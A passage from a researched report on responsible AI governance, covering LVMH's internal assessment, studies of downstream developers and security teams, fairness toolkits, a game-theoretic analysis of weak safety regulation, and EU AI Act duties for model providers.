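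Specialists disagree about how much to centralise, but few would do without a central team. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team*, half of a panel of 12 experts agreed that companies should manage responsible AI centrally, and 11 of the 12 mentioned central management in their written comments. The article recommends combining a central team with responsibility at project level, much as ARGO does. However, the panel was small, and its members gave opinions rather than comparing companies that had tried each approach.

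### How far the study can be trusted

LVMH helped to design the assessment, supplied the evidence and employed most of the authors. It also belongs to a Stanford HAI programme for corporate affiliates, which supported the research financially. The company therefore had an interest in the result and several opportunities to influence it.

The findings are nonetheless fairly unflattering, which makes them easier to believe, since a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to let its staff report that its guidance was often too vague to use. LVMH's involvement also gave the researchers access to people and documents that outsiders rarely see. The team presented the work to staff as a learning exercise, not an audit, reasoning that people become defensive when they feel judged. This probably made the interviews franker, but it also meant that the team did not determine whether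 any unit complied with the charter.

The choice of systems limits what the study can show about the whole group. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues call their selection representative, but LVMH deliberately favoured important and risky algorithms. Those may have had better safeguards than minor ones because more people were watching them, or they may have had worse problems. In their conclusion, the authors refer to an assessment "across 50+ business units", but their description of the method mentions only selected units.

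The team also left out systems that units had bought from other companies. It might have found larger gaps if it had included them, because they might well have been harder to govern. A Maison that buys a chatbot cannot complete the training-data part of a model card unless the supplier provides the information, and LVMH's central team cannot build a fairness test into the supplier's software.

ARGO is a proposal. The team did not compare units that used it with units that did not, or measure whether incidents became rarer after its introduction, and no one appears to have tested it independently. The framework fits the way LVMH already shared algorithms while preserving the autonomy of its Maisons, which should make it easier for the company to accept. However, this does not show whether stronger central control would have worked better.

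### What has happened since

LVMH has continued to combine shared technology with local plans. In January 2026, its chief omnichannel and data officer, Gonzague de Pirey, told a retail conference that every Maison had drawn up its own plan for using AI, and that the plans had enough in common for the Maisons to share many of the systems behind them (Retail TouchPoints, *AI in Luxury*, 2026). He also mentioned strong governance and "responsible officers" at group level. For example, Céline's own agent, Celia, runs on the group's AI platform and helps shop and office staff with product information and internal procedures (Observer, *LVMH CEO Bernard Arnault Says He Uses A.I. Weekly to Design Products*, 2026).

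At the same conference, a Louis Vuitton executive said the company measures its progress partly by how much employees use new AI tools. This measure gives managers a reason to spread AI quickly. Unless they are also measured on completing model cards or bias audits, they have less reason to slow down to do them.

LVMH has included the charter in its staff training. In late 2025 it launched "AI for All", a programme intended to train all 211,000 employees and backed by the charter and a governance framework. The source is Public Technologies' *LVMH répond aux questions écrites d’actionnaires avant assemblée générale* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's answers to shareholders. Training could help with the team's second finding if it teaches people which tests suit which systems, but a general introduction to AI would help much less.

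The same summary shows that LVMH can run checks centrally when it chooses to. In 2025 the group coordinated 4,630 audits of 4,216 suppliers and subcontractors through a shared platform. There appears to be no comparable public figure for its AI systems.

Alliancy's *Gonzague de Pirey, nouveau Chief Digital & Innovation Officer de LVMH* reports that de Pirey will be in charge of digital technology, data and innovation for the whole group from January 2027. One person with that much authority could enforce the minimum standards. But the job's stated purpose is to help the Maisons develop new uses of AI, and an officer whose success depends on spreading AI may be reluctant to suspend a popular system.

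Evidence from comparable companies is thin. Linda Leopold spent six years building responsible AI into the fashion retailer H&M through what she describes as a combination of governance and culture. She argues in MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Ethics Strategy Lessons From H&M Group* that formal procedures alone are not enough. Her account supports the LVMH team's view that a written policy achieves little by itself but, like theirs, it comes from an insider.

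Hermès, one of LVMH's closest competitors, chose a more central arrangement. In 2025 it told shareholders that it would set up a committee to list all its AI projects, assess their risks and approve who was responsible for them, according to FashionUnited's *Hermès to form an Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee*. Neither company appears to have published how many systems it has reviewed, changed and stopped. Figures from both would let outsiders begin to compare a central committee with ARGO's layers.

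## What developers who build on others' models do about safety

LVMH's business units had a charter, templates and a group team that could advise them. A programmer who downloads a model and builds it into an app may have none of these. Such programmers usually adapt a pre-trained model, which another organisation has already trained for general tasks, because training one from scratch takes a lot of money and expertise. They then decide which safeguards to add before the public uses their product.

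In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 of these developers for about an hour each, surveyed another 86, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems in use. They found most interviewees through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 13 of the 667 users they contacted there took part, so the interview sample may lean towards people who already cared about the subject.

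### What developers meant by safety

When interviewers asked an open question about "AI safety", people described problems with their own products. One was trying to stop a model from giving answers that were offensive or broke local law. Another listed users who trick the model or steal data, racist output, invented facts, and serious bugs in code copied from a model. A third thought mainly of privacy and whether documents supported the model's answers. A guard model might catch the racist output, but not the invented facts or the bugs.

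When the conversation turned to carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewers steered it back to technical failures, so the study cannot show that developers are unconcerned about those two topics.

The survey respondents rated the importance of eight kinds of risk, and the averages ranged only from 4.21 to 4.56 out of 5. Few developers will tell a researcher that a risk is unimportant. Irresponsible or unintended use had the lowest average but figured in 31% of the incidents, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that developers neglect it. The evidence for this is weak, because harmful or biased output scored only 0.03 points higher and the incidents came from other people's products, including self-driving cars.

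### Choosing, testing and monitoring a model

The interviewees were much more likely to describe testing a system they had built than studying the model they were about to build on:

| Stage | Practice | Interviewees who described it (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Studying information about the model | 5 |
| | Examining the contents of datasets | 3 |
| | Working out which topics are sensitive for the users | 3 |
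| Building and testing | Testing for failures | 14 |
| | Revising the model or system in response | 11 |
| | Putting together a set of test cases | 10 |
| | Filtering what goes in or comes out | 7 |
| After release | Collecting users' feedback | 9 |
| | Monitoring what goes in and comes out | 7 |

The low numbers in the first three rows come from what 16 interviewees happened to mention. They cannot be checked against the survey, because Gao and colleagues asked respondents only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had described. This rule also excluded filtering and monitoring, so the survey does not show how many developers use a guard model. One interviewee ran Meta's Llama Guard on his model's answers.

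Half of the interviewees trusted that their suppliers had already dealt with possible failures. One said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." But a company's reputation is a poor guide to how well its products handle a particular language. Meta's guard model, for instance, missed many harmful prompts from Taiwan.

"Testing" also covered very different amounts of work. One developer picked questions at random and checked whether the answers were safe. Another automatically scored answers for privacy and had people check the low-scoring ones. A third rewrote test questions that assumed American culture. A developer of speech recognition for children in rural areas went further, working with local organisations to collect recordings of different accents and retraining the model on them.

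Survey respondents tested more often for bad behaviour by the model than for misuse by its users. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical task), the averages were 3.22 for bad behaviour and 2.94 for misuse.

Collecting feedback had the lowest average of the practices in the survey, at 2.86, and 13% of respondents never did it. Several open-source developers told interviewers that they released their software "as is" and rarely read users' comments afterwards. Microsoft's failure to act on complaints about its chatbot in India therefore looks less unusual, although Microsoft had far more staff to read them.

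### How far documentation helped

Poor documentation tied with a shortage of staff as the biggest obstacle in the survey, at 4.26 out of 5. But only four of the 16 interviewees had raised poor documentation, and survey respondents tended to agree with every obstacle on the list.

Developers complained that suppliers often publish little or nothing about how they tested a model or dataset for failures. Published test results may also have little to do with the developer's product. For example, a bank could find excellent published scores for a model on general knowledge but none on questions about mortgages.

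Gao and colleagues want suppliers to publish fuller model cards and update them with each new version. This would help developers who look for such information, but only five interviewees described doing so. The others might read better documents if they existed, or they might still rely on the supplier's reputation. The study does not show which, and the answer matters to a supplier deciding whether to pay for fuller model cards.

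Between 24% and 34% of the developers surveyed gave their own documentation low priority, depending on the type of risk. One interviewee described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for failures. People who use these developers' products may therefore know even less than the developers did.

Employers' instructions could be just as vague. One interviewee's company prohibited any "untrusted third-party library" without defining the term, so the team sometimes had to decide for itself what counted. Another company required staff to encrypt datasets before transferring them. A small team relied on a spoken agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office.

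### The growth in toolkit use since 2022

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. One of its subjects is toolkits, which are software packages for examining models. Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, for example, calculate whether a model treats groups of people differently.

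Studies from before 2022 consistently found that few practitioners knew these toolkits. Studies since 2023 found many practitioners using them and adapting them to their own work. Comparing separate studies does not measure the rate of use, and the kind of people interviewed may also have changed. One of the later studies was of specialists in AI fairness, who would be expected to know the tools. Vaast offers better evidence of change, having interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. They had noticed a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, but this is evidence about attitudes rather than toolkit use.

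Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes one of the toolkits. Even so, the review discusses at length how toolkits fail.

### Training, support and fit

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do this work well. For example, many users of fairness toolkits do not understand the difference between two common measures, disparate impact and equal opportunity.

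Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. Sixty of the men and 45 of the women would repay a loan. The lender's model approves 80% of the people in each group who would repay, and nobody else:

men approved = 0.8 × 60 = 48

women approved = 0.8 × 45 = 36

Disparate impact compares the approval rates of the two groups. Women's rate is three-quarters of men's (36/48 = 0.75), so this measure shows a gap. Equal opportunity compares the rates among applicants who would repay. Both rates are 80%, so this measure shows no gap. The lender has to decide which comparison matters, and the software cannot make that choice. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used selected measures to argue that their model was fair. LVMH's teams had similar difficulty working out which measures applied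 to their products.

More than 120 papers also report a lack of organisational support. Companies gave responsible AI teams too few staff and too little time before launch, and managers resisted work that cost money or caused delay. Start-ups had more trouble than large companies. Szulanski found that ability mattered more than motivation when companies transferred practices internally, but we can't tell from these counts whether the same is true here, because most of the papers report both problems.

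Finally, more than 100 papers found that tools and guidelines were too general for the product. A 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies were struggling to apply guidelines from large technology firms because these did not correspond to particular stages of development. Existing toolkits mostly examine a model's output, so they give little help to a team that is still choosing its data. Standard fairness toolkits were designed for systems that sort people or things into classes and do not measure whether a chatbot manipulates someone's emotions over a long conversation.

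Only 19 of the papers proposed a tool for a particular product, industry or stage of work. One of these tools, Farsight, helps developers anticipate harms while writing a prototype, and its makers designed it with ten practitioners. Such collaboration should improve the tool's fit, but it also ties the tool to the needs of the practitioners who took part.

### Who is missing from the research

Nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the United States, about 80% of the papers in one passage and 38% in another, but it was the largest source of participants by either figure.

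The review is therefore of little use for checking the cases from Singapore, Taiwan and India. It reports that technically trained practitioners in several Asian studies were enthusiastic about progress and played down responsible AI. The Taiwanese engineers who built TWGuard do not fit that description. GovTech's engineers do not fit it either, although the review excluded studies that covered only the public sector. A handful of papers is too few to generalise about a continent whose laws, languages and companies differ so much.

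Most of the studies concern predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants, rather than chatbots. Of the papers, 106 used interviews, while only three observed people at work and two ran controlled experiments, so the findings are mostly what practitioners told researchers about themselves.

### Safeguards that security staff recommend but do not use

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, studied people who know a lot about risk. They interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. The interviewees came from 17 organisations, most of them in Western Europe, and all had used language models.

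Many interviewees complained that general-purpose models lacked information about their organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because large encrypted transfers at night resemble theft. Nearly all the interviewees suggested retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. A model given the backup schedule could have classified the transfers as harmless. Only one interviewee reported using retrieval.

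Participants also proposed fine-tuning models (training them further) on a centre's own data, but none had done it. They recommended running models on their own machines to prevent leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services at work. One security chief said employees forwarded data to their private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

Some of the gap comes from how Thurner and colleagues ran the interviews. They asked people to draw an ideal workflow and then suggest protections for it, and people asked to imagine a better system will naturally propose things they do not yet have. Even so, many were already using language models for real work and felt that competitors and attackers left them little choice.

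They gave mostly practical reasons for doing without these safeguards. Fine-tuning needs examples and machine-learning expertise, which the centres lacked, and one analyst considered the effort disproportionate. Retrieval needs access to the organisation's data, but many customers had bought security products that did not work well together. These are limits on absorptive capacity, even though the interviewees were experts in a neighbouring field.

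Human checking was more common, and most described it as standing practice, though a few admitted that they did not always check. One manager predicted that people who find a model reliable will skip one review, then another, until the model is making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. Some interviewees thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, but others found models most useful for junior staff, who are least able to spot them.

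### Parts that pass alone and fail together

A deployer could install every recommended safeguard and still have an unsafe system. Neumann and Singh argue that most tests examine either a model by itself or a finished application from the outside. Model tests miss whatever the deployer adds. Application tests may reveal a bad answer without showing which part caused it, and may miss parts that run only in certain conditions.

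In the example of the overwhelmed employee, the classifier classifies the employee's message together with recent ones about deadlines and late nights, which a database supplies. The chatbot then writes an answer suited to a crisis. Testing the database or the chatbot separately might reveal no fault, because the database found relevant messages and the chatbot followed its instructions.

A hypothetical calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the bank in Budapest translates customers' messages into English so that an English-language guard model can check them. The translator handles 95% of ordinary messages correctly, and the guard catches 90% of harmful English ones. A manager might multiply the two rates and expect to catch about 86 of every 100 harmful messages:

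0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

But the translator turns 40 of every 100 abusive messages into polite complaints, which the guard lets through. It catches 90% of the remaining 60:

0.90 × 60 = 54

The multiplication fails because the translator's mistakes are concentrated in the messages that matter most. GovTech suspected a similar problem when machine-translated training texts made its classifier much worse in Tamil.

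Testing the whole chatbot, as GovTech's Litmus does, would uncover the problem if the test included abusive Hungarian messages. This is probably the best option for a small deployer. Neumann and Singh would reply that the bank would still not know whether to replace the translator or the guard, and that different companies may control the two. They want ways to trace data from one part to the next. Their paper is conceptual, and they do not measure how often such interactions cause harm or whether tracing would be worth its cost.

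### Removal, neglect and lack of skill

People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download, and altered versions circulate widely. An outsider who finds a product without a working safeguard may therefore suspect that somebody removed it, but there are other explanations.

People deliberately remove a safeguard only if they know it exists and do not want it. Their motive may be harmless, as when TWGuard's makers used a model without refusals to write training prompts. Gao and colleagues do not list removal among the practices they describe, though an interviewee who had removed a safeguard for a bad reason would be unlikely to say so.

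Neglect means that a developer could have added or maintained a safeguard but did something else. The open-source developers who seldom read users' comments are an example, since reading them takes little expertise.

Developers who lack skill may try to make a system safer and fail. In a 2022 study cited by Deng and colleagues, people using fairness toolkits tried to prevent bias by deleting the column that recorded each person's sex. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other information, such as occupation. Deleting the column also makes the bias harder to measure.

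Training and clearer documentation can help with a lack of skill. They do less about neglect, which is more likely to change if a manager sets aside time for safety work or refuses to launch without it. Neither remedy will stop someone who understands a safeguard and wants to remove it. Neglect is not always distinguishable from lack of skill, however. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 83% of respondents agreed that a shortage of staff was an obstacle. A small company may be unable to afford a specialist, but a large company without one has chosen not to hire one.

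### Do toolkits excuse firms from changing their incentives?

Critics object that toolkits let companies appear responsible while still rewarding speed and profit. Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2024 in which organisations adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harms. Practitioners in other studies feared that their work was becoming box-ticking because they had no time to do it properly. This is close to what Kostova and Roth call ceremonial adoption, except that some of these practitioners believed in the practice but lacked the means to carry it out.

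The review draws on the legal scholar Edelman, who described how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law by creating personnel procedures that could become detached from any real reform. Courts sometimes accepted these procedures as evidence of good faith. A company that can show a regulator its toolkit reports might benefit in the same way, even if nobody acts on the reports.

The objection is persuasive where a company buys a toolkit and changes nothing else, but companies would not necessarily change their incentives if toolkits did not exist. Before toolkits became common, companies had the same profit motives, and practitioners had to build their own tests. Some companies told staff to respond to public scandals instead of looking for bias. Toolkits at least make the work cheaper, which matters when a manager is deciding whether to allow it.

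There is also some evidence that organisational support changes how people use the tools. Voria and colleagues found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their employers supported learning about and adopting toolkits. Elsewhere, companies judged employees' performance partly on good documentation, which motivated people to keep doing this laborious work. Neither finding comes from a controlled experiment. Companies that support this work may also hire people who would have done it anyway, so the support may have less effect than it appears to.

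Outside pressure can help teams get support for safety work. Practitioners cite regulation when they ask for a budget, and in two recent studies teams got more support for explaining their models once customers asked for it. A business that buys an AI system can therefore influence its supplier by asking for test results before it signs. A loan applicant whom the system scores cannot do this because they are not the supplier's customer.

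## Rules that place safety duties on model providers and on deployers

A legislature can make a lender's AI supplier publish its test results, which a loan applicant cannot do, and can order the lender to test the system itself. Voluntary arrangements, such as the joint board at Microsoft and OpenAI, work only while the companies cooperate. A law has more force, but legislators must decide which companies to bind, and their choice also affects the companies they leave out. For example, a company may decide to do less safety work if it knows its customer has to meet a safety standard.

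In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analysed this response mathematically, without using data on real companies. They found that a weak rule aimed only at companies that adapt AI models can make the finished products less safe than no rule at all. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the work on 20 July 2026, and Yildirim (2026) reported the publication the next day in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*.

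### The players and their payoffs

The analysis takes the form of a game with three parties. A regulator sets minimum safety levels, called floors. A provider builds a general-purpose AI model. A deployer, which Laufer and colleagues call a domain specialist, adapts the model for one use and sells the result. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the provider, θ₀, and a floor for the deployer, θ₁. A floor of zero means no rule.
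2. The provider brings the model to a safety level b₀, which must be at least θ₀, or withdraws.
3. The deployer sees b₀ and brings the product to a final safety level b₁, which must be at least θ₁, or withdraws.
4. The two companies sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue rises in proportion to b₁. Each company's costs rise with the square of its own effort, which means that every further improvement costs more than the last. The payoffs are

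provider's profit = s × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

deployer's profit = (1 − s) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

Here s is the provider's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety work is for each company. The units are arbitrary.

### How a floor of 0.40 lowers safety

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without a rule, the deployer adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, because beyond that point its costs rise faster than its half of the revenue. The provider can predict this, so it knows that any safety it builds in will carry through to the final product. It also stops at 0.25, for the same reason:

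final safety = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50

each company's profit = 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875

The regulator now requires the deployer's product to reach 0.40 and asks nothing of the provider. The product already exceeds this, so neither company needs to change anything. However, the provider can now make more money by doing no safety work at all, because the deployer has to reach 0.40 without its help:

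provider's profit = 0.5 × 0.40 − 0² = 0.20

deployer's profit = 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.40² = 0.04

The provider loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs. The deployer still makes a small profit, so it complies instead of withdrawing. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the deployer works harder than before.

Without the rule, the provider could not have gained by doing no safety work. The deployer would still have added only 0.25, and the provider's profit would have been 0.125. The floor guarantees that the deployer will make up the difference, so until the product's safety passes 0.40, any safety work by the provider saves the deployer effort but brings in no extra revenue.

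With an equal revenue split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, so safety can fall by up to a quarter. Below 0.375, the provider would lose too much revenue by cutting its effort. Laufer and colleagues found that the harmful range widens as the provider's share of revenue grows. If the provider keeps 80%, a floor of 0.31 can lower final safety to 0.31. If it keeps 20%, only a floor above 0.45 has this effect.

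A rule meant to raise safety can still lower it when the companies are allowed to renegotiate their revenue shares. In an example in the paper, the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the deployer, and the companies then agree on the split that maximises their combined profit. The provider ends up with about 88% of the revenue, the deployer makes no profit, and final safety falls very slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49.

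### Floors for the provider or for both

The same formulas give the results of other rules, again with an equal split:

| Rule | Provider's effort | Deployer's effort | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Deployer must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
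| Provider must reach 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Provider must reach 0.10, deployer 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| Provider must reach 0.50, deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule that applies only to the deployer raises safety but leaves the deployer worse off. With a floor of 0.60, the provider does just enough to keep the deployer from withdrawing and earns more than under any other rule in the table.

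A rule that applies only to the provider never lowers safety in this game. If the floor is below 0.25, the provider does the same as before. If the floor is above 0.25, the provider does more and the deployer still adds its usual 0.25.

Weak rules for both companies can lower safety, as the fifth row shows. The stricter rules in the last row double final safety and leave both companies better off than with no rule.

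A provider and a deployer may need a law to make them both richer, because the deployer would gain by breaking a voluntary agreement. Suppose they promised each other to do 0.50 each. Once the provider had done its part, the deployer could add only 0.25 and make 0.3125, more than the 0.25 it would get by keeping its promise. The provider can foresee that it would be left with 0.125, so it never makes the deal. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, and suggest that this may be why companies sometimes call for it. There are less flattering explanations, such as a large company's hope that smaller rivals will be unable to afford compliance.

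### When the result holds

In the fuller version of the game, the companies invest in performance as well as safety. A company that adds x units of performance and y units of safety pays

cost = a × x² + b × y² + 2k × x × y

The last term describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If k is positive, safety work makes performance more expensive. If it is negative, each makes the other cheaper. Customers pay p for a unit of performance and q for a unit of safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the deployer will lower safety if, for both companies, k is smaller than each of these:

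√(a × b), a × q / p, b × p / q

The second condition, that customers value safety enough for companies to provide some without being told to, matters most in practice. If customers pay only for performance, and safety work does not make performance cheaper, companies do no safety work without a rule, so a weak rule cannot make matters worse.

This limits the warning considerably. Many people whom AI systems can harm, such as the children whose risk scores Eticas audited in Latin America, are not customers. If nobody is paying for their protection, even a modest duty on the agency using the system could only help, by the logic of this game. The danger is greater where buyers already demand some safety, as a bank might when choosing a chatbot for its customers.

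The proof also assumes the quadratic costs above, though Laufer and colleagues expect similar results for other forms. It shows that a harmful floor exists just below the level of safety companies would reach anyway. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting the floor well above that level, but would first have to measure what companies would do without a rule.

### Liability, reputation and sales abroad

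The regulator in the game enforces floors with strict penalties, but the provider cannot be sued and its past failures do not affect its reputation. Laufer and colleagues did not model these two incentives, but they can be added by giving the provider an extra 0.10 for each unit of its own safety work. Without a rule, the provider would then do 0.30 units of safety work and final safety would be 0.55. With a floor of 0.45 on the deployer, the provider would do only 0.05 units and final safety would fall to 0.45.

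Liability and reputation therefore raise safety in this example but do not remove the problem. A court would do more if it required a fixed standard of care from providers, which would work like a floor on the provider. European law is moving some way towards holding model makers liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. A general-purpose model could be such a component. The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help a customer whom a chatbot had only insulted.

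A safety rule in one country can also make products less safe in another. Suppose the provider sells one model to a deployer in each of two countries. With no rules, it would put in 0.50 of effort, because it earns revenue from both, and each product would reach 0.75. One country then sets a floor of 0.70 for its deployer. By the same formulas, the provider cuts its effort to 0.25. The product in that country falls to 0.70, while the product in the other country, which had no say in the rule, falls further, to 0.50.

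This example depends on the provider making one model for everybody. A provider that can cheaply make a separate version for each country could cut back only where there is a rule.

### Competition and measurement

Laufer and colleagues leave competition between providers for later research. Competition could weaken their result, because a deployer whose profit has fallen from 0.188 to 0.04 has a strong reason to switch to a provider that does more safety work. Switching would be harder for some deployers, such as GovTech, whose Singlish classifier relies on OpenAI's embedding model. Competition could also strengthen the result if providers win customers mainly through low prices or early release.

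The game also treats safety as one quantity and assumes the deployer can supply whatever the provider leaves out. In practice, the two companies often do different kinds of work, as Laufer himself describes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. A company that builds software for summarising doctors' notes can check the summaries and arrange for people to review them, but cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model. If a deployer cannot reach the floor without the provider's help, a provider that wants the sale has to keep helping.

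The game also assumes that the deployer never makes the model less safe, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that retraining a model for better performance can damage its safeguards. Another assumption is that everyone obeys the rule. In the first example, suppose the provider cuts its effort to zero because it expects the deployer to reach 0.40, but the deployer complies only on paper and adds its usual 0.25. Final safety would then be 0.25, half the level without a rule. Ceremonial adoption would do more damage here than in a company where it only gives the head office a false idea of what its factories are doing.

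There appears to be no documented case of a provider reducing its safety work because the law made deployers responsible for it. Laufer writes that the game-theory model does not measure any existing law or show whether audits, taxes or liability would work best. The model gives regulators more reason to ask how unregulated companies will respond to a law than to expect any particular law to fail.

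### Choosing whom to regulate

A common alternative in legal thinking is to give the duty to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) includes this among the factors that shape intervention, and describes measures aimed further up the supply chain as blunter. A model provider told to prevent bad mortgage advice might make its model refuse to discuss mortgages at all. A bank deploying the model could be more precise because it knows its own products.

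Laufer rejects the search for a single company best placed to carry safety duties, since a rule for one company changes what the others do. A legislature could address this concern and still give each company the duties it can perform most cheaply, by checking that no company's duties allow another to stop safety work it was already doing.

Williams and colleagues expect that providers will need a legal duty to reduce the risks from later modifications of their models, for example by restricting what customers can change. They would regulate companies that modify models only if those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Companies that modify models are numerous and varied, and regulation is a greater burden for small ones. However, a duty on providers could make them too restrictive, and might leave a regulator unable to act when a provider's safeguards fail.

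### What a model provider must tell others in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on both providers and deployers, but it uses "deployer" more narrowly than this chapter has so far. Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, while a company that builds a system on somebody else's model is a "downstream provider". The bank in Budapest would be both, because it builds its own chatbot and runs it.

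Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to prepare documentation for companies that intend to build it into their systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system that can include it
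- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and how the provider distributes the model
- how the model works with other hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model, such as instructions and tools
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it

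Most of this would help an engineer connect the model to a website, but much less would help the bank decide whether the model is safe in Hungarian. Annex XII does not list test results, whereas the separate documentation that providers must keep for regulators includes their evaluation results. The bank could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without figures for Hungarian, but the provider could reply that the Act also protects its trade secrets.

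A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and architecture, is exempt from preparing the Annex XII documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for dangers that the most capable models could spread across society. A programmer who downloads an open model may therefore have no right to the documentation, although part of what it would contain is already public.

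Many safety tools probably fall outside Article 53 as well. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Jigsaw's Perspective only scores comments, and the OpenAI embedding model behind LionGuard 2 only turns text into numbers. Article 53 would then not require the suppliers of such tools to update a document for users when they change the tools.

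### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that sign its transparency chapter agree to fill in a standard form, publish contact details for requests, and give companies that build on the model the parts of the form intended for them. If one of these companies needs more information to understand the model or comply with the law, the provider should normally supply it within 14 days. The team in Budapest could use the published contact details to send its question about Hungarian.

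The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It focuses on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, so a chatbot's failure to understand insults in Hungarian is outside its main concerns. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filters, training the model to refuse requests, and offering tools that help others reduce the risks. Providers can choose among these if their choice is adequate, so the Code encourages them to supply safety tools but does not require it.

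Signatories also agree to make it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report serious incidents. A similar arrangement could have helped Microsoft in India, though rudeness from a chatbot would not normally count as a serious incident.

In 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Both still had to comply with Article 53 of the AI Act, but neither had promised to answer requests for information within 14 days.

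### When a company takes on a provider's duties

Retraining a general-purpose model can make a company the provider of a new one. Williams and colleagues complained in March 2025 that the Act left it unclear when this happens. Under a rough test in the Commission's later guidelines, a company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

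Hardly any deployer will reach the one-third threshold. If the original provider trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a company that retrained the whole model would have to use about 5 trillion. If the bank retrained it three times on 20,000 letters of 500 tokens each, it would use 30 million tokens, about 1/170,000 of the amount needed.

This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification affects safety. A company could remove a model's safeguards using very little computing power and stay far below the threshold. However, the threshold is only indicative, and the Commission could still consider how much a modification had changed the risk.

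Article 25 covers finished systems used for purposes that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring people or judging whether they can repay a loan. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The bank's chatbot is not high-risk while it answers questions about overdrafts. If the bank bought a general office assistant and used it to assess loan applicants, the bank would take on the much heavier duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

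The assistant's original maker would then have to supply information, reasonable technical access and other help, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. This exception gives makers an incentive to put such a ban in their terms, whether or not they expect customers to obey it. A customer that ignores the ban must meet all the duties without the maker's help.

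Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This is the Act's most direct answer to the problem Laufer and colleagues describe, because it makes suppliers help meet a standard that applies to the provider. However, the parties negotiate the details, and a small company has little leverage over the developer of a leading model.

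### Enforcement and the postponed dates

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. There appears to be no public record of a fine so far.

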